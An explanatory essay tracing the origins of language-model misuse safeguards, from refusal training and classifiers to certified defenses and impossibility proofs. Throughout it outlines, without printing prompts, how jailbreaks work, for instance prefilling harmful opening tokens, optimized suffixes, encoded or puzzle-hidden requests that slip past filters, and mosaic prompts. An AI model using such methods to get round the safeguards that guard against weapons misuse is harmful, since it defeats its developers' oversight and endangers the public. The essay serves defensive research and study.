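# Where AI misuse safeguards came from: attack and repair, or theories of robustness

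## What the safeguards are and how their origin can be judged

Companies that offer large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to keep people from using them for serious harm, such as making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its developer trained it or set it up to refuse. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a novice who wants to make a weapon needs many answers and cannot tell correct ones from wrong ones, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use.

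Developers now defend their models with adversarial training, methods that act on a model's internal computations, and separate classifiers that check inputs and outputs. Results differ widely between companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, tested flagship models against 1,500 prepared attacks in June and July 2026. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field of misuse. Of the 500 attacks put together by an experienced specialist, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none were on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The test left out attacks that adapt to the model being attacked, so a clean score does not prove a model secure. Timm and colleagues credit the best safeguards to "more than a year of iteration". That may well be right, but it does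 not show where the ideas came from or whether any theory predicted which of them would work.

The origin of misuse safeguards matters because it bears on an older dispute about whether AI safety advances mainly by trial and error or by conceptual insight. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and is a co-author of the *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, favors trial and error. "We can evolve our mitigations and safeguards incrementally with our models," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that experiments can check from conceptual work, which rests on "just thinking about it" and has, in his view, a much weaker record. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy defended conceptual work, objecting that conceptual progress is "load-bearing" even in ordinary science,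 since two measurements may disagree because of an unnoticed assumption. Misuse safeguards are a favorable case for Leike's side. Where a person can read a transcript and see that it is harmful, as *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* points out, developers can find the fault, fix it and try again. They cannot count on that with a system smarter than its overseers, so the larger dispute would remain open even if attack and repair had produced every jailbreak defense now in use.

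### Refusal training and what developers added to it

Refusal training means training a model to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model example answers and then reward it for the answers that human raters prefer. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two causes for the failures of this training, at a time when ChatGPT users were trading jailbreaks on social media and developers were already updating their models against them. The first is competing objectives. A model also learns to follow instructions and to continue a text in a likely way, and a prompt can make those goals conflict with refusal. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers only a small part of the vast range of text a model learns from, so the model may understand a harmful request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse it.

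Wei and colleagues then used both ideas to design new attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. These succeeded on over 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 that they had adapted from the developers' own red-team exercises, even though safety training had targeted those prompts. A red team is a group of people, or a program, that attacks a system with its owner's consent to find its weaknesses.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found a cruder problem, which is that safety training mainly changes a model's predictions for the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a harmful answer. They measured this by comparing models with and without safety training, token by token. They also took a version of Llama-2-7B that had no safety training and gave harmful answers to 68.6% of test requests. When they made its replies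 begin with an apology and a refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer to safety-trained models, the attack success rate, meaning the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden output, rose from near zero to over 50%.

Safety training can also affect later tokens in a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that suppresses harmful tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training between the 20th and the 100th token. The paper attributes its models' better resistance to attacks that supply the opening of a response to this stronger suppression. The coverage problem is harder to fix. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests it with combined attacks, on the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when used together.

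Since refusal training leaks, developers have added three families of safeguard.

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it resists them. Robust optimization, its mathematical form, searches for the worst attack the rules allow and trains the model against it.

Another family of safeguards works on representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally at each layer for a given piece of text. A circuit breaker changes the model so that its representations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called representation rerouting. A probe is a small classifier that reads the representations and scores them for harm, without changing the model.

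A classifier safeguard is a separate model, or a probe, that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic text generated from a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Such a system has to keep its false-positive rate low, meaning the share of harmless requests that it flags or blocks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later added probes to Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), so the families overlap.

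Surveys tend to sort defenses by where they are applied. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), for instance, groups them into prompt-level, model-level and system-level defenses. This helps engineers but does not show where a defense came from.

### Adversarial examples and the allowed changes

The practice of training against attacks is older than chatbots and comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r to an image x that would make a network f give a chosen wrong label l:

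minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

The last condition keeps all m pixel values within their legal range. An exact solution is hard to compute, so they approximated it. For every image they tried, they found a change that people could barely see. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise is far less harmful. The network still classified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly under tailored changes about one-sixteenth as large.

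This was an experimental surprise because it contradicted the usual assumption that a tiny change to a picture does not change a good classifier's answer. The explanations came later, and theorists are still working on them, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an early explanation of why small changes to an image can fool a classifier. It assumed that an attacker could change each pixel by at most a small amount ε. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the total by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. If m = 1 and each of 10,000 pixels changes by only 0.01, the total changes by 100. If real networks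 behave roughly like this, a one-step attack that needs little computation should fool them. In a test on a digit-reading network, the attack caused errors on 89.4% of the altered images, and training on such images reduced that figure to 17.9%.

A fixed set of allowed changes makes mathematical analysis possible. If each pixel can change by at most ε, for example, a researcher can search for the worst allowed change, train against it, or try to prove that no allowed change works. The result is a robustness theory, an account, stated before testing, of which attacks a defense withstands and why.

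Real attackers may not obey the rule. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) set out a range of possible rules, from allowing only changes that no human could detect to allowing any input at all. They complained that most defense papers studied tightly restricted changes without naming an attacker who would have to keep to those restrictions. One of their counterexamples is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter. He can crop the picture or film a television screen, because his audience only wants to see the fight.

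Jailbreaks are at the unconstrained end of the range of attacks. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why nobody has found a natural limit on what a jailbreak prompt may contain. With images, the right answer depends on the input. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog and the model answers "dog", the model is correct, so the rules for image attacks must limit how much of the image can change. A jailbreaker wants an answer that the model should never give, whatever the prompt, so any text is allowed. Rando and colleagues conclude that there is "little hope to build defenses upon principled foundations", and urge researchers who want scientific understanding to work on smaller problems that they can state exactly.

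Some of the dates below for the years between image recognition and current chatbots come from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public benchmark for jailbreak attacks and defenses.

| Date | Method | What it does | Account in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Training on adversarial examples | Mixes altered data into training, at first to improve ordinary accuracy | Szegedy and colleagues |
| 2014 | Fast adversarial training | Makes fresh altered images with a one-step attack | Goodfellow and colleagues |
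| 2017 | Robust optimization | Trains against the worst allowed change that a search can find | Rando and colleagues |
| 2019 | Certified defense by random smoothing | Gives a guarantee for changes below a stated size | Rando and colleagues |
| 2022 | Refusal training from human feedback | Rewards a chatbot for declining harmful requests | Rando and colleagues |
| 2023 | Perplexity filter | Flags prompts that are improbable as language | *JailbreakBench* |
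| 2023 | SmoothLLM | Scrambles copies of a prompt slightly and compares the answers | *JailbreakBench* |
| 2024 | Adversarial training of language models | Trains a chatbot on jailbreaks | *JailbreakBench* |
| June 2024 | Circuit breakers | Disrupt representations behind harmful output | Zou and colleagues |
| January 2025 | Constitutional Classifiers | Screen inputs and outputs; in service from May 2025 | Sharma and colleagues |
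| July 2025 | Layered safeguards on ChatGPT Agent | Combine several defenses in an OpenAI product | Timm and colleagues |
| January 2026 | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Judge answers together with their prompts, and add probes | Cunningham and colleagues |

### Four sources and how to tell them apart

A defense can grow out of an attack-and-patch cycle, in which an attack succeeds, the developer changes the defense to stop it, and somebody attacks the new defense. Gilmer and colleagues explain why this partly works. An attacker who settles on a procedure without looking at the defense produces a stable stream of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train on them. The defender loses that advantage when the attacker moves second with an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defense under test. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that such attacks fully or substantially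 broke 12 well-known defenses.

Mathematical robustness theory starts from the other end, with a set of allowed attacks from which the defense follows.

The study of model internals is a third source. Researchers had learned to find and alter the representations behind particular behaviors, and Zou and colleagues used that work to build circuit breakers. They argued that although there is no limit to what an attacker can write, a harmful answer still has to pass through the model's representations, so the defender can intervene there. This is a kind of conceptual insight, but not a theory of robustness, because it does not specify which attacks the defense must withstand.

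Another source is ordinary security engineering, which draws little from machine learning. Sharma and colleagues justify using several classifiers with the "swiss-cheese" model from the study of accidents, in which every layer has holes and a second layer covers some of the holes in the first. Most real safeguards have more than one of these sources, and four tests help judge how much each contributed.

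The reason designers give for a safeguard is the easiest evidence to find and the weakest, since they may have come up with it afterward. Still, it can be informative. Anthropic described being able to adapt its constitution quickly to new attacks as a merit, which means the designers expected to make repairs from the start.

*Did a known attack come first?* Some attack precedes nearly every defense, so order in time alone proves little. The test is useful when the design answers a particular attack. Cunningham and colleagues are unusually explicit about this connection. They describe two classes of attack that got past the earlier classifiers, then present the redesign as the remedy.

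One way to judge a safeguard's origin is to check where knowledge of attacks entered its training data or tuning, which can happen indirectly. Zou and colleagues call their method "attack-agnostic", yet they chose its settings with the help of attack cases from a public benchmark. For the first Constitutional Classifiers, a language model used descriptions of known jailbreak techniques to write new attacks for the training set.

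*Did a theory predict the result before the test?* This is the hardest criterion to meet. Goodfellow and colleagues met it with their one-step attack, and Wei and colleagues met it with the jailbreaks they derived from their two causes of failure. Both predicted that an attack would succeed. Predicting that a defense will hold is much harder, because one unforeseen attack is enough to refute the prediction.

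The written record limits all four tests, because papers present a finished design and leave out most of the false starts. Sharma and colleagues mention only in a footnote that they began with classifiers that worked from a prompt, without special training, and had outsiders attack those first. In another footnote, they say that they omit certain details to keep the system secure. Timm and colleagues redact parts of their successful jailbreaks for a similar reason. Developers also update models in service without reporting it, as Rando and colleagues complain, so an outsider often cannot tell which version failed or what the repair was. Published papers probably understate what attack and repair contributed, because describing a repair may help the next attacker, while a company has little reason to hide an attractive rationale.

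## Guarantees, impossibility proofs and threat models

The most ambitious product of robustness theory is the certified defense, which comes with a proof that no attack from a stated set can succeed. Researchers in image recognition turned to such proofs because stronger attacks kept breaking existing defenses. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes the aim as escaping a "cat-and-mouse game".

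Their method starts from any ordinary classifier f. To label an image x, a program makes many copies of it, adds random noise to each, and runs f on all of them. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that comes up most often:

g(x) = the label c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the strength of the noise. Suppose there are only two labels and f gives the leading one to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then no change to the image shorter than

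R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and R ≈ 0.64. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, so an attacker with a budget of 0.64 could change one pixel by about 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

The proof works by finding the worst possible f. Altering the image by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. The worst f divides the labels along a flat boundary perpendicular to that shift, and even then the leading label keeps a share of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, this share falls from 90% to about 75% for a change of length 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.64. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f. Because the proof assumes nothing about how f works, it applies to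 networks too large for earlier certification methods.

The guarantee covers only some images and is slow to compute. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images, but Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer at radius 0.5 for only 49%. At radius 3, they could certify at best 12%. The program also has to estimate p by sampling, which took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds per image and left up to a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate.

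Even here, other researchers had already proposed similar uses of noise as practical tricks, without proof. Theory showed how far those tricks could be trusted.

### Certificates for prompts

Text has no equivalent of a slight change in an image's brightness, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Certified defenses for language models therefore measure changes by the number of tokens added or characters altered.

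*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure called erase-and-check. Suppose a filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker tries to mislead the filter by adding up to d tokens to the end of P. The defense deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to d of them, and runs the filter on each shortened version. One of those versions is P itself, which the filter flags, so the attack fails whatever tokens were added.

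The certified detection rate is therefore at least the filter's ordinary detection rate on plain harmful requests, and measuring it doesn't require running an attack. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier trained for the job. A harmless prompt passes only if every shortened version passes too. With up to 20 deletions, 97% of harmless prompts passed with Llama 2 and 98% with the small classifier.

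The number of filter runs needed depends on where the attacker may put the extra tokens. If they must all come at the end, 21 runs are enough to handle up to 20 of them. If they may be scattered anywhere, the defense has to try deleting every possible set, and a prompt of 120 tokens contains about 3 × 10²² different sets of 20. Kumar and colleagues worked out this scattered case although they knew of no attack that used it. It is about as clear an example as the field offers of a defense that preceded its attack. However, the version that keeps the guarantee is far too slow to use, and the faster variants they also offered give it up.

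Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted smoothing more directly. Their defense makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and gets the model's answer to every copy. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority on whether the attack worked. If a scrambled copy defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that the defense holds is

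Σ (N choose t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

With ten copies and α = 0.8 this comes to 99.4%. With α = 0.4 it falls to 37%, so the result depends heavily on α. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that the attack is a suffix, a string added after the request, and that it fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. They took this assumption from experiments on GCG, an automated search for near-gibberish suffixes. Changing a tenth of the characters in those suffixes made most of them fail. The theorem therefore describes a weakness that they had first observed in a known attack.

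SmoothLLM cut that attack's success rate on the model Vicuna from 98% to below 1%. It only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that produces readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4. The defense also multiplies the number of model runs by N, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary questions. Llama 2's accuracy on one test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%.

Neither certificate covers a reworded request. If an attacker recasts a harmful question as a scene in a novel, deleting tokens won't uncover the original question, and there is no fragile suffix to scramble. The filter or the model may still recognize the request, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces random typos with rewrites that preserve the meaning. Its support for the method is experimental, from tests on three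 models and three attacks. It is hard to see how anyone could certify the method, because a certified radius needs a unit of distance and nobody has a reliable one for meaning.

### Proofs that a defense must fail

Other theorists tried to show that whole classes of defense cannot work. Their proofs are valid, but the conclusions depend on their assumptions more than a reader would guess from the papers' titles.

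Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a language model as a blend of an ill-behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before anyone has typed a prompt, which is a different quantity from the α in SmoothLLM. Refusal training makes it small. But a model's continuation depends on the preceding text, so each sentence that is more typical of the ill-behaved part increases that part's weight. Suppose α is one in a million and every added sentence is ten times as likely under the ill-behaved part. After six sentences the two parts have about equal weight, and after three more the ill-behaved part has about a thousand times the weight of the other. Wolf and colleagues prove that a long enough prompt can bring out any behavior whose weight is above zero.

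The proof requires that the two parts stay distinguishable, so that further sentences keep adding evidence. It applies to refusal training, to protective instructions placed before the user's prompt, and to choosing the best of several answers. Wolf and colleagues deliberately left out methods that alter internal representations, and the theorem does not cover a separate classifier that blocks the harmful answer after the model produces it. A developer could also avoid the theorem's conclusion by removing a behavior entirely or by limiting prompt length. The theorem explained a known failure more than it predicted a new one, since users were already jailbreaking ChatGPT by asking it to play a villain. Wolf and colleagues cite this as a demonstration of their result.

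A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), analyzes average behavior. It derives the largest improvement in a reward score that training can achieve for a given amount of drift from the original model. Picking the best of N answers comes close to this limit in its experiments on safety and summarization. This is compatible with Wolf and colleagues' result, because a method can be nearly optimal on average and still fail on one carefully chosen prompt.

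*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters, starting with Rice's theorem. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Chatbots write programs, so no filter can correctly sort every program into malware and harmless code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

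Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does hold for short outputs. If a user and a model share a code and the model encodes its answer, any innocent-looking string might be a harmful answer in disguise, so a filter with access only to the output must block everything or nothing. The argument assumes that the model can encode reliably and that the filter doesn't have the code. But the user normally has to explain the code to the model, and a filter on the input can check for that explanation. They do not prove a matching result for inputs, although they argue that Rice's theorem applies again when prompts contain programs.

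Glukhov and colleagues also describe mosaic prompts, where a user collects harmless pieces of information in separate conversations and combines them. No filter that judges one answer at a time can rule this out. The user does need to know how the pieces fit, which hinders beginners much more than experts. They conclude that companies should treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely on measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

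The most far-reaching of these results, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), builds on a cryptographic tool called the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation that using more computers cannot shorten. Solving the standard version means finding the remainder when r^(2ᵗ) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to start with r and square t times in a row. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, for example, ten squarings give a remainder of 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 = 7 × 11, and so can divide the exponent 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder 4, and compute 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far larger values of t.

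In a proof by Ball and colleagues, an attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle and hides it in the random choices that generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but a filter that runs much faster than the model does not, and without the solution it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. They conclude that filters external to a model cannot be enough to make it safe.

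The assumption about speed is realistic, because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would hardly be worth having. It is less realistic to assume a model that looks for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds in them, and Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016 through a flaw once considered a theoretical curiosity. The warning is fair, but it rests on an analogy. Their setting also treats the model as untrusted, whereas a company guarding against misuse usually worries about the user and has trained the model itself.

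Ball and colleagues prove a companion result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies only where nobody can readily judge from the text whether an answer is harmful. They say that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to determine. A chemist can recognize instructions for making a nerve agent by reading them, so the result has little bearing on the misuse that developers worry about most. It matters more for something like a complicated business plan whose harm appears only when somebody carries it out.

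Work in 2026 has continued in the same direction with narrower claims. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will process. It proves limits for wrappers around a model that preserve its usefulness and are continuous, meaning that they treat similar prompts similarly. The paper warns against reading this as proof that defense is futile. A filter that either passes or blocks each prompt changes abruptly at its threshold, so the proof appears not to cover it.

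Each of these proofs rules out a perfect guarantee under some set of conditions. A company that wants to know whether a particular filter will stop 90% or 99.9% of attacks learns almost nothing from them.

### The purple problem

Another kind of reasoning had more practical effect because it changed what developers were trying to do. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Jailbreaking is Best Solved by Definition*, pointed out that a defense consists of a definition of forbidden output and a means of enforcing it, and that it can fail because of either one. To isolate enforcement, they chose a definition that could not be wrong, under which an output is forbidden if and only if it contains the word "purple".

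They then trained three small models never to produce the word. With the best training method, the models avoided it 100% of the time on ordinary test questions, but less than 4% of the time when GCG-optimized suffixes were added. Training on those suffixes restored the rate to 100%. Kim and colleagues then optimized new suffixes against the retrained models, which lowered it to between 0% and 9%. Defenses that inspect or alter the prompt did little better. A filter for improbable text, for example, stopped every plain suffix attack but at most a quarter of the attacks adapted to it. The attackers in these tests had full access to the models' weights, which users of a commercial chatbot do not have.

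Checking the finished output for the word worked perfectly, as expected. Kim and colleagues concluded that the hard part is obtaining a good definition, because an output filter can then enforce it.

Their evidence from real definitions is more interesting than the perfect score. They filtered answers to ordinary reading-comprehension questions with the classifier that the HarmBench benchmark uses to judge whether an attack has succeeded. It rejected 64.3% of the answers, which shows that a definition that looks adequate for scoring attacks can be useless in a product.

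The argument is weakest in its step from "purple" to actual harm. A program can search for a word without error, but a filter for weapons instructions is itself a trained model that an attacker can fool. Definition and enforcement then become hard to separate. An encoded recipe, like those Glukhov and colleagues discuss, is harmful but may fall outside the definition the filter has learned. Kim and colleagues accept that such gaps will occur, and argue that enforcing the same flawed definition earlier would only add more gaps.

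### Why universal jailbreaks became the target

A threat model describes an attacker: who they are, what they want and what they can do. Sharma and colleagues used one to replace the hopeless goal of stopping every jailbreak with the narrower goal of stopping those that give a novice serious help toward a chemical or biological weapon. A novice needs many answers and cannot check them, so serious help has to be reliably accurate and cover the great majority of the questions that come up. Sharma and colleagues also require the answers to be detailed and specific, because general knowledge is available elsewhere.

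Sharma and colleagues targeted universal jailbreaks because such a jailbreak meets all three conditions. Their argument also provides a test that a defense can pass. A system may leak a few answers and still succeed, provided that no single strategy obtains detailed answers to nearly all the questions. The argument does not cover experts who are missing one fact, or harms that require only one answer.

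Sharma and colleagues modeled a weapons project as a chain of N steps to show how much partial protection might help. They gave the attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and a 40% chance of a partial one, based on their most successful red teamer, who got fully detailed answers to six of ten questions. In a simplified version where only detailed answers count, the chance of completing all N steps is 0.6ᴺ, which is about 8% for five steps, 0.6% for ten and 0.004% for twenty.

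These figures depend heavily on the steps being independent. If 60% of attackers had a universal jailbreak, a method that works on every question, and the rest had nothing that worked, the average success rate per step would still be 60%. But the chance of completing ten steps would also be 60%, a hundred times higher than if the steps were independent. The independent model therefore shows how much a defense helps once universal jailbreaks are gone, and cannot be used to argue that they are unlikely.

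Repeated attempts also help the attacker. Even a novice can recognize a refusal and try again. If an attacker could make three independent attempts at each step and recognize any success, the chance per step would rise to 93.6% and the chance of completing ten steps to about 52%. The need to verify answers prevents this, so the argument depends heavily on the condition of reliable accuracy.

The assumption that all steps are equally hard errs in the other direction. In Sharma and colleagues' trial, only four reports contained a successful answer to the most resistant question, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. If five steps had a 90% chance of success and five had 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the chance of completing the chain would drop to 0.14%. Sharma and colleagues rightly call their model illustrative. It helps explain why blocking a few essential answers may be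 enough, but it gives no usable estimate of risk.

### Layers of filters

Independence is also the crux of layered, "swiss-cheese" defense. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever either one flags. If their misses are independent, an attack gets past both 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. If both miss exactly the same attacks, the second filter adds nothing and the figure stays at 10%. With a correlation of ρ between the misses, the rate is

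0.01 + 0.09ρ

so a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%. A correlation that sounds moderate removes half of the benefit.

Some correlation is likely, because developers often train their filters on similar data and build them from related models, and because an attacker who can keep trying will look for whatever gets past both. Developers can counter this by giving the filters different information or by training one on the other's mistakes, which could even push the rate below 1%. Adding a filter can also mean that more honest users are flagged by mistake. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the two together may flag up to 2%.

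Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of prompts from their red-team trial and found that about 14% of attacks succeeded with refusal training alone. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. So the output classifier missed roughly a quarter of the successful attacks that had passed the input classifier. Judging how independent the two classifiers are also requires the output classifier's miss rate when used alone. Later measurements of the correlation between classifiers directly address the question of independence.

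A system can also have two stages without having two layers in this sense. In the 2026 design by Cunningham and colleagues, classifiers that use little computation screen all traffic and send only suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. An attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage independently missed 10% of attacks, the whole system would miss 19%, more than either stage alone. This design saves computation and reduces false alarms, but it is safe only if the first stage flags exchanges very readily.

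### Which ideas reached deployed safeguards

The threat model has the best-documented influence. Anthropic built its classifiers to defend against universal jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues still judged the 2026 system by whether any attack could get detailed answers to all eight of their target questions. Layering is just as clear in the design, but the idea came from safety engineering and did not depend on a theorem about language models.

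The purple problem probably also contributed. When Sharma and colleagues explain that an output classifier counters many common universal jailbreaks, they cite a 2024 paper by Kim and others, very likely this one. The constitution is also, in effect, a long definition of forbidden output, though the resemblance doesn't prove that the idea came from the paper.

The connection to the impossibility proofs is looser. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up coded communication, the gap that Glukhov and colleagues' argument leaves open. But encoded jailbreaks were already circulating, so experience with attacks could have led to the same design. Likewise, the 2026 system's use of internal probes fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that external filters are insufficient, but Cunningham and colleagues give robustness and reduced computation as their reasons.

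Certified defenses had the least effect on these systems. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, base their case for robustness on more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Certificates also have practical drawbacks. Erase-and-check wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of harmless prompts, while the 2026 classifiers refused 0.05% of production traffic (the two sets of prompts differ, but the gap is very large). Ten-copy smoothing requires running the model ten times, whereas Sharma and colleagues' improved classifiers increased computation by 23.7%. Neither certified method would guarantee protection against an attacker who rephrased the question.

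## Adversarial training in images and in language models

Adversarial training gives up the certificate but, in its mathematical form, keeps a fixed set of allowed attacks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what such training should achieve:

minimize over θ: E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image and y for its correct label. The loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and S is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as any change of at most ε per pixel. The maximum inside the brackets is the loss under the most damaging allowed change, which the attacker tries to find. The developer chooses weights that minimize this loss, averaged over all images (E). A developer who brought this average close to zero would know that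 almost no allowed change could fool the network.

### Projected gradient descent

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues searched for it with projected gradient descent. The program starts at a random point among the allowed changes. It computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the loss, and moves every pixel a small step in that direction. If a pixel is now more than ε from its original value, the program sets it back to the limit, which is the projection step. It then computes a new gradient and takes another step.

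A classifier with two inputs shows the procedure. Its weights are (2, −1), the input is (1, 1), and a positive score means the correct label. The score is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.4, and lowering the first coordinate and raising the second reduces the score. With steps of 0.3, the search first reaches (0.7, 1.3), where the score is 0.1. The next step would lead to (0.4, 1.6), which is outside the limits, so the projection moves it back to (0.6, 1.4). There the score is 1.2 − 1.4 = −0.2, and the label is wrong.

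The developer now trains on the altered input. Suppose the training rule adds half of that input to the weights, which makes them (2.3, −0.3). The worst allowed input is still (0.6, 1.4), but it now scores 0.96, so no allowed change can flip the label.

In this example a single large step would have found the same worst case, because the gradient of a linear classifier is the same everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes as the input changes, so a single large step can miss the worst case. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on one-step attacks with a large ε, the networks learned to handle the images those attacks produced but had no resistance to projected gradient descent.

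The claim that several steps are enough rests on experiment. For individual images, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, and therefore that a network that resisted this search would resist all such attacks. The argument for the outer minimization is also incomplete. It uses a theorem that requires smooth functions, which these networks are not, so Mądry and colleagues relied instead on their observation that the loss did go down.

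Their network for handwritten digits labeled 98.8% of unaltered images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Their network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, labeled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% when an attack could change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They invited other researchers to break both networks.

### The record of broken image defenses

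In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from one machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, but all were claimed to resist an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what the paper called obfuscated gradients. They randomized the image, for example, or passed it through a step that has no gradient. This deprived the attacker's search of useful gradients, but did not eliminate the changes to the image that could fool the network. By estimating the gradients another way, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

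Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 47% accuracy under attack, about what they had reported. The ninth defense also used adversarial training, but relied partly on one-step attacks to save computation. It kept 15% accuracy against changes to the images that were half as large.

Researchers responded by testing their defenses with adaptive attacks, and by 2020 nearly all of them did so, but it did not help much. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), including Carlini and Mądry, got around all thirteen newer defenses they tested, using only well-known attack tools. Many of the papers they examined had added a new idea to adversarial training and claimed that the combination was stronger. Many of these combinations turned out to be weaker than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training no longer found damaging images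 reliably.

That finding may explain why adversarial training held up better than its rivals. A defense that only makes the attacker's search fail looks excellent until somebody improves the search. Adversarial training needs a search that works, because the network learns from the attacks it finds. Mądry and colleagues were also more modest about their method, calling 46% "far from satisfactory", while several of the broken defenses had come with much stronger claims.

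Little has changed since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 paper on attacks that use altered images, reviews this record and finds that adversarial training still withstands adaptive tests. The paper also lists three drawbacks of the method: it scales poorly to large models, it lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and its protection against one kind of alteration does not carry over to others.

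### Whether the theory came from the attacks

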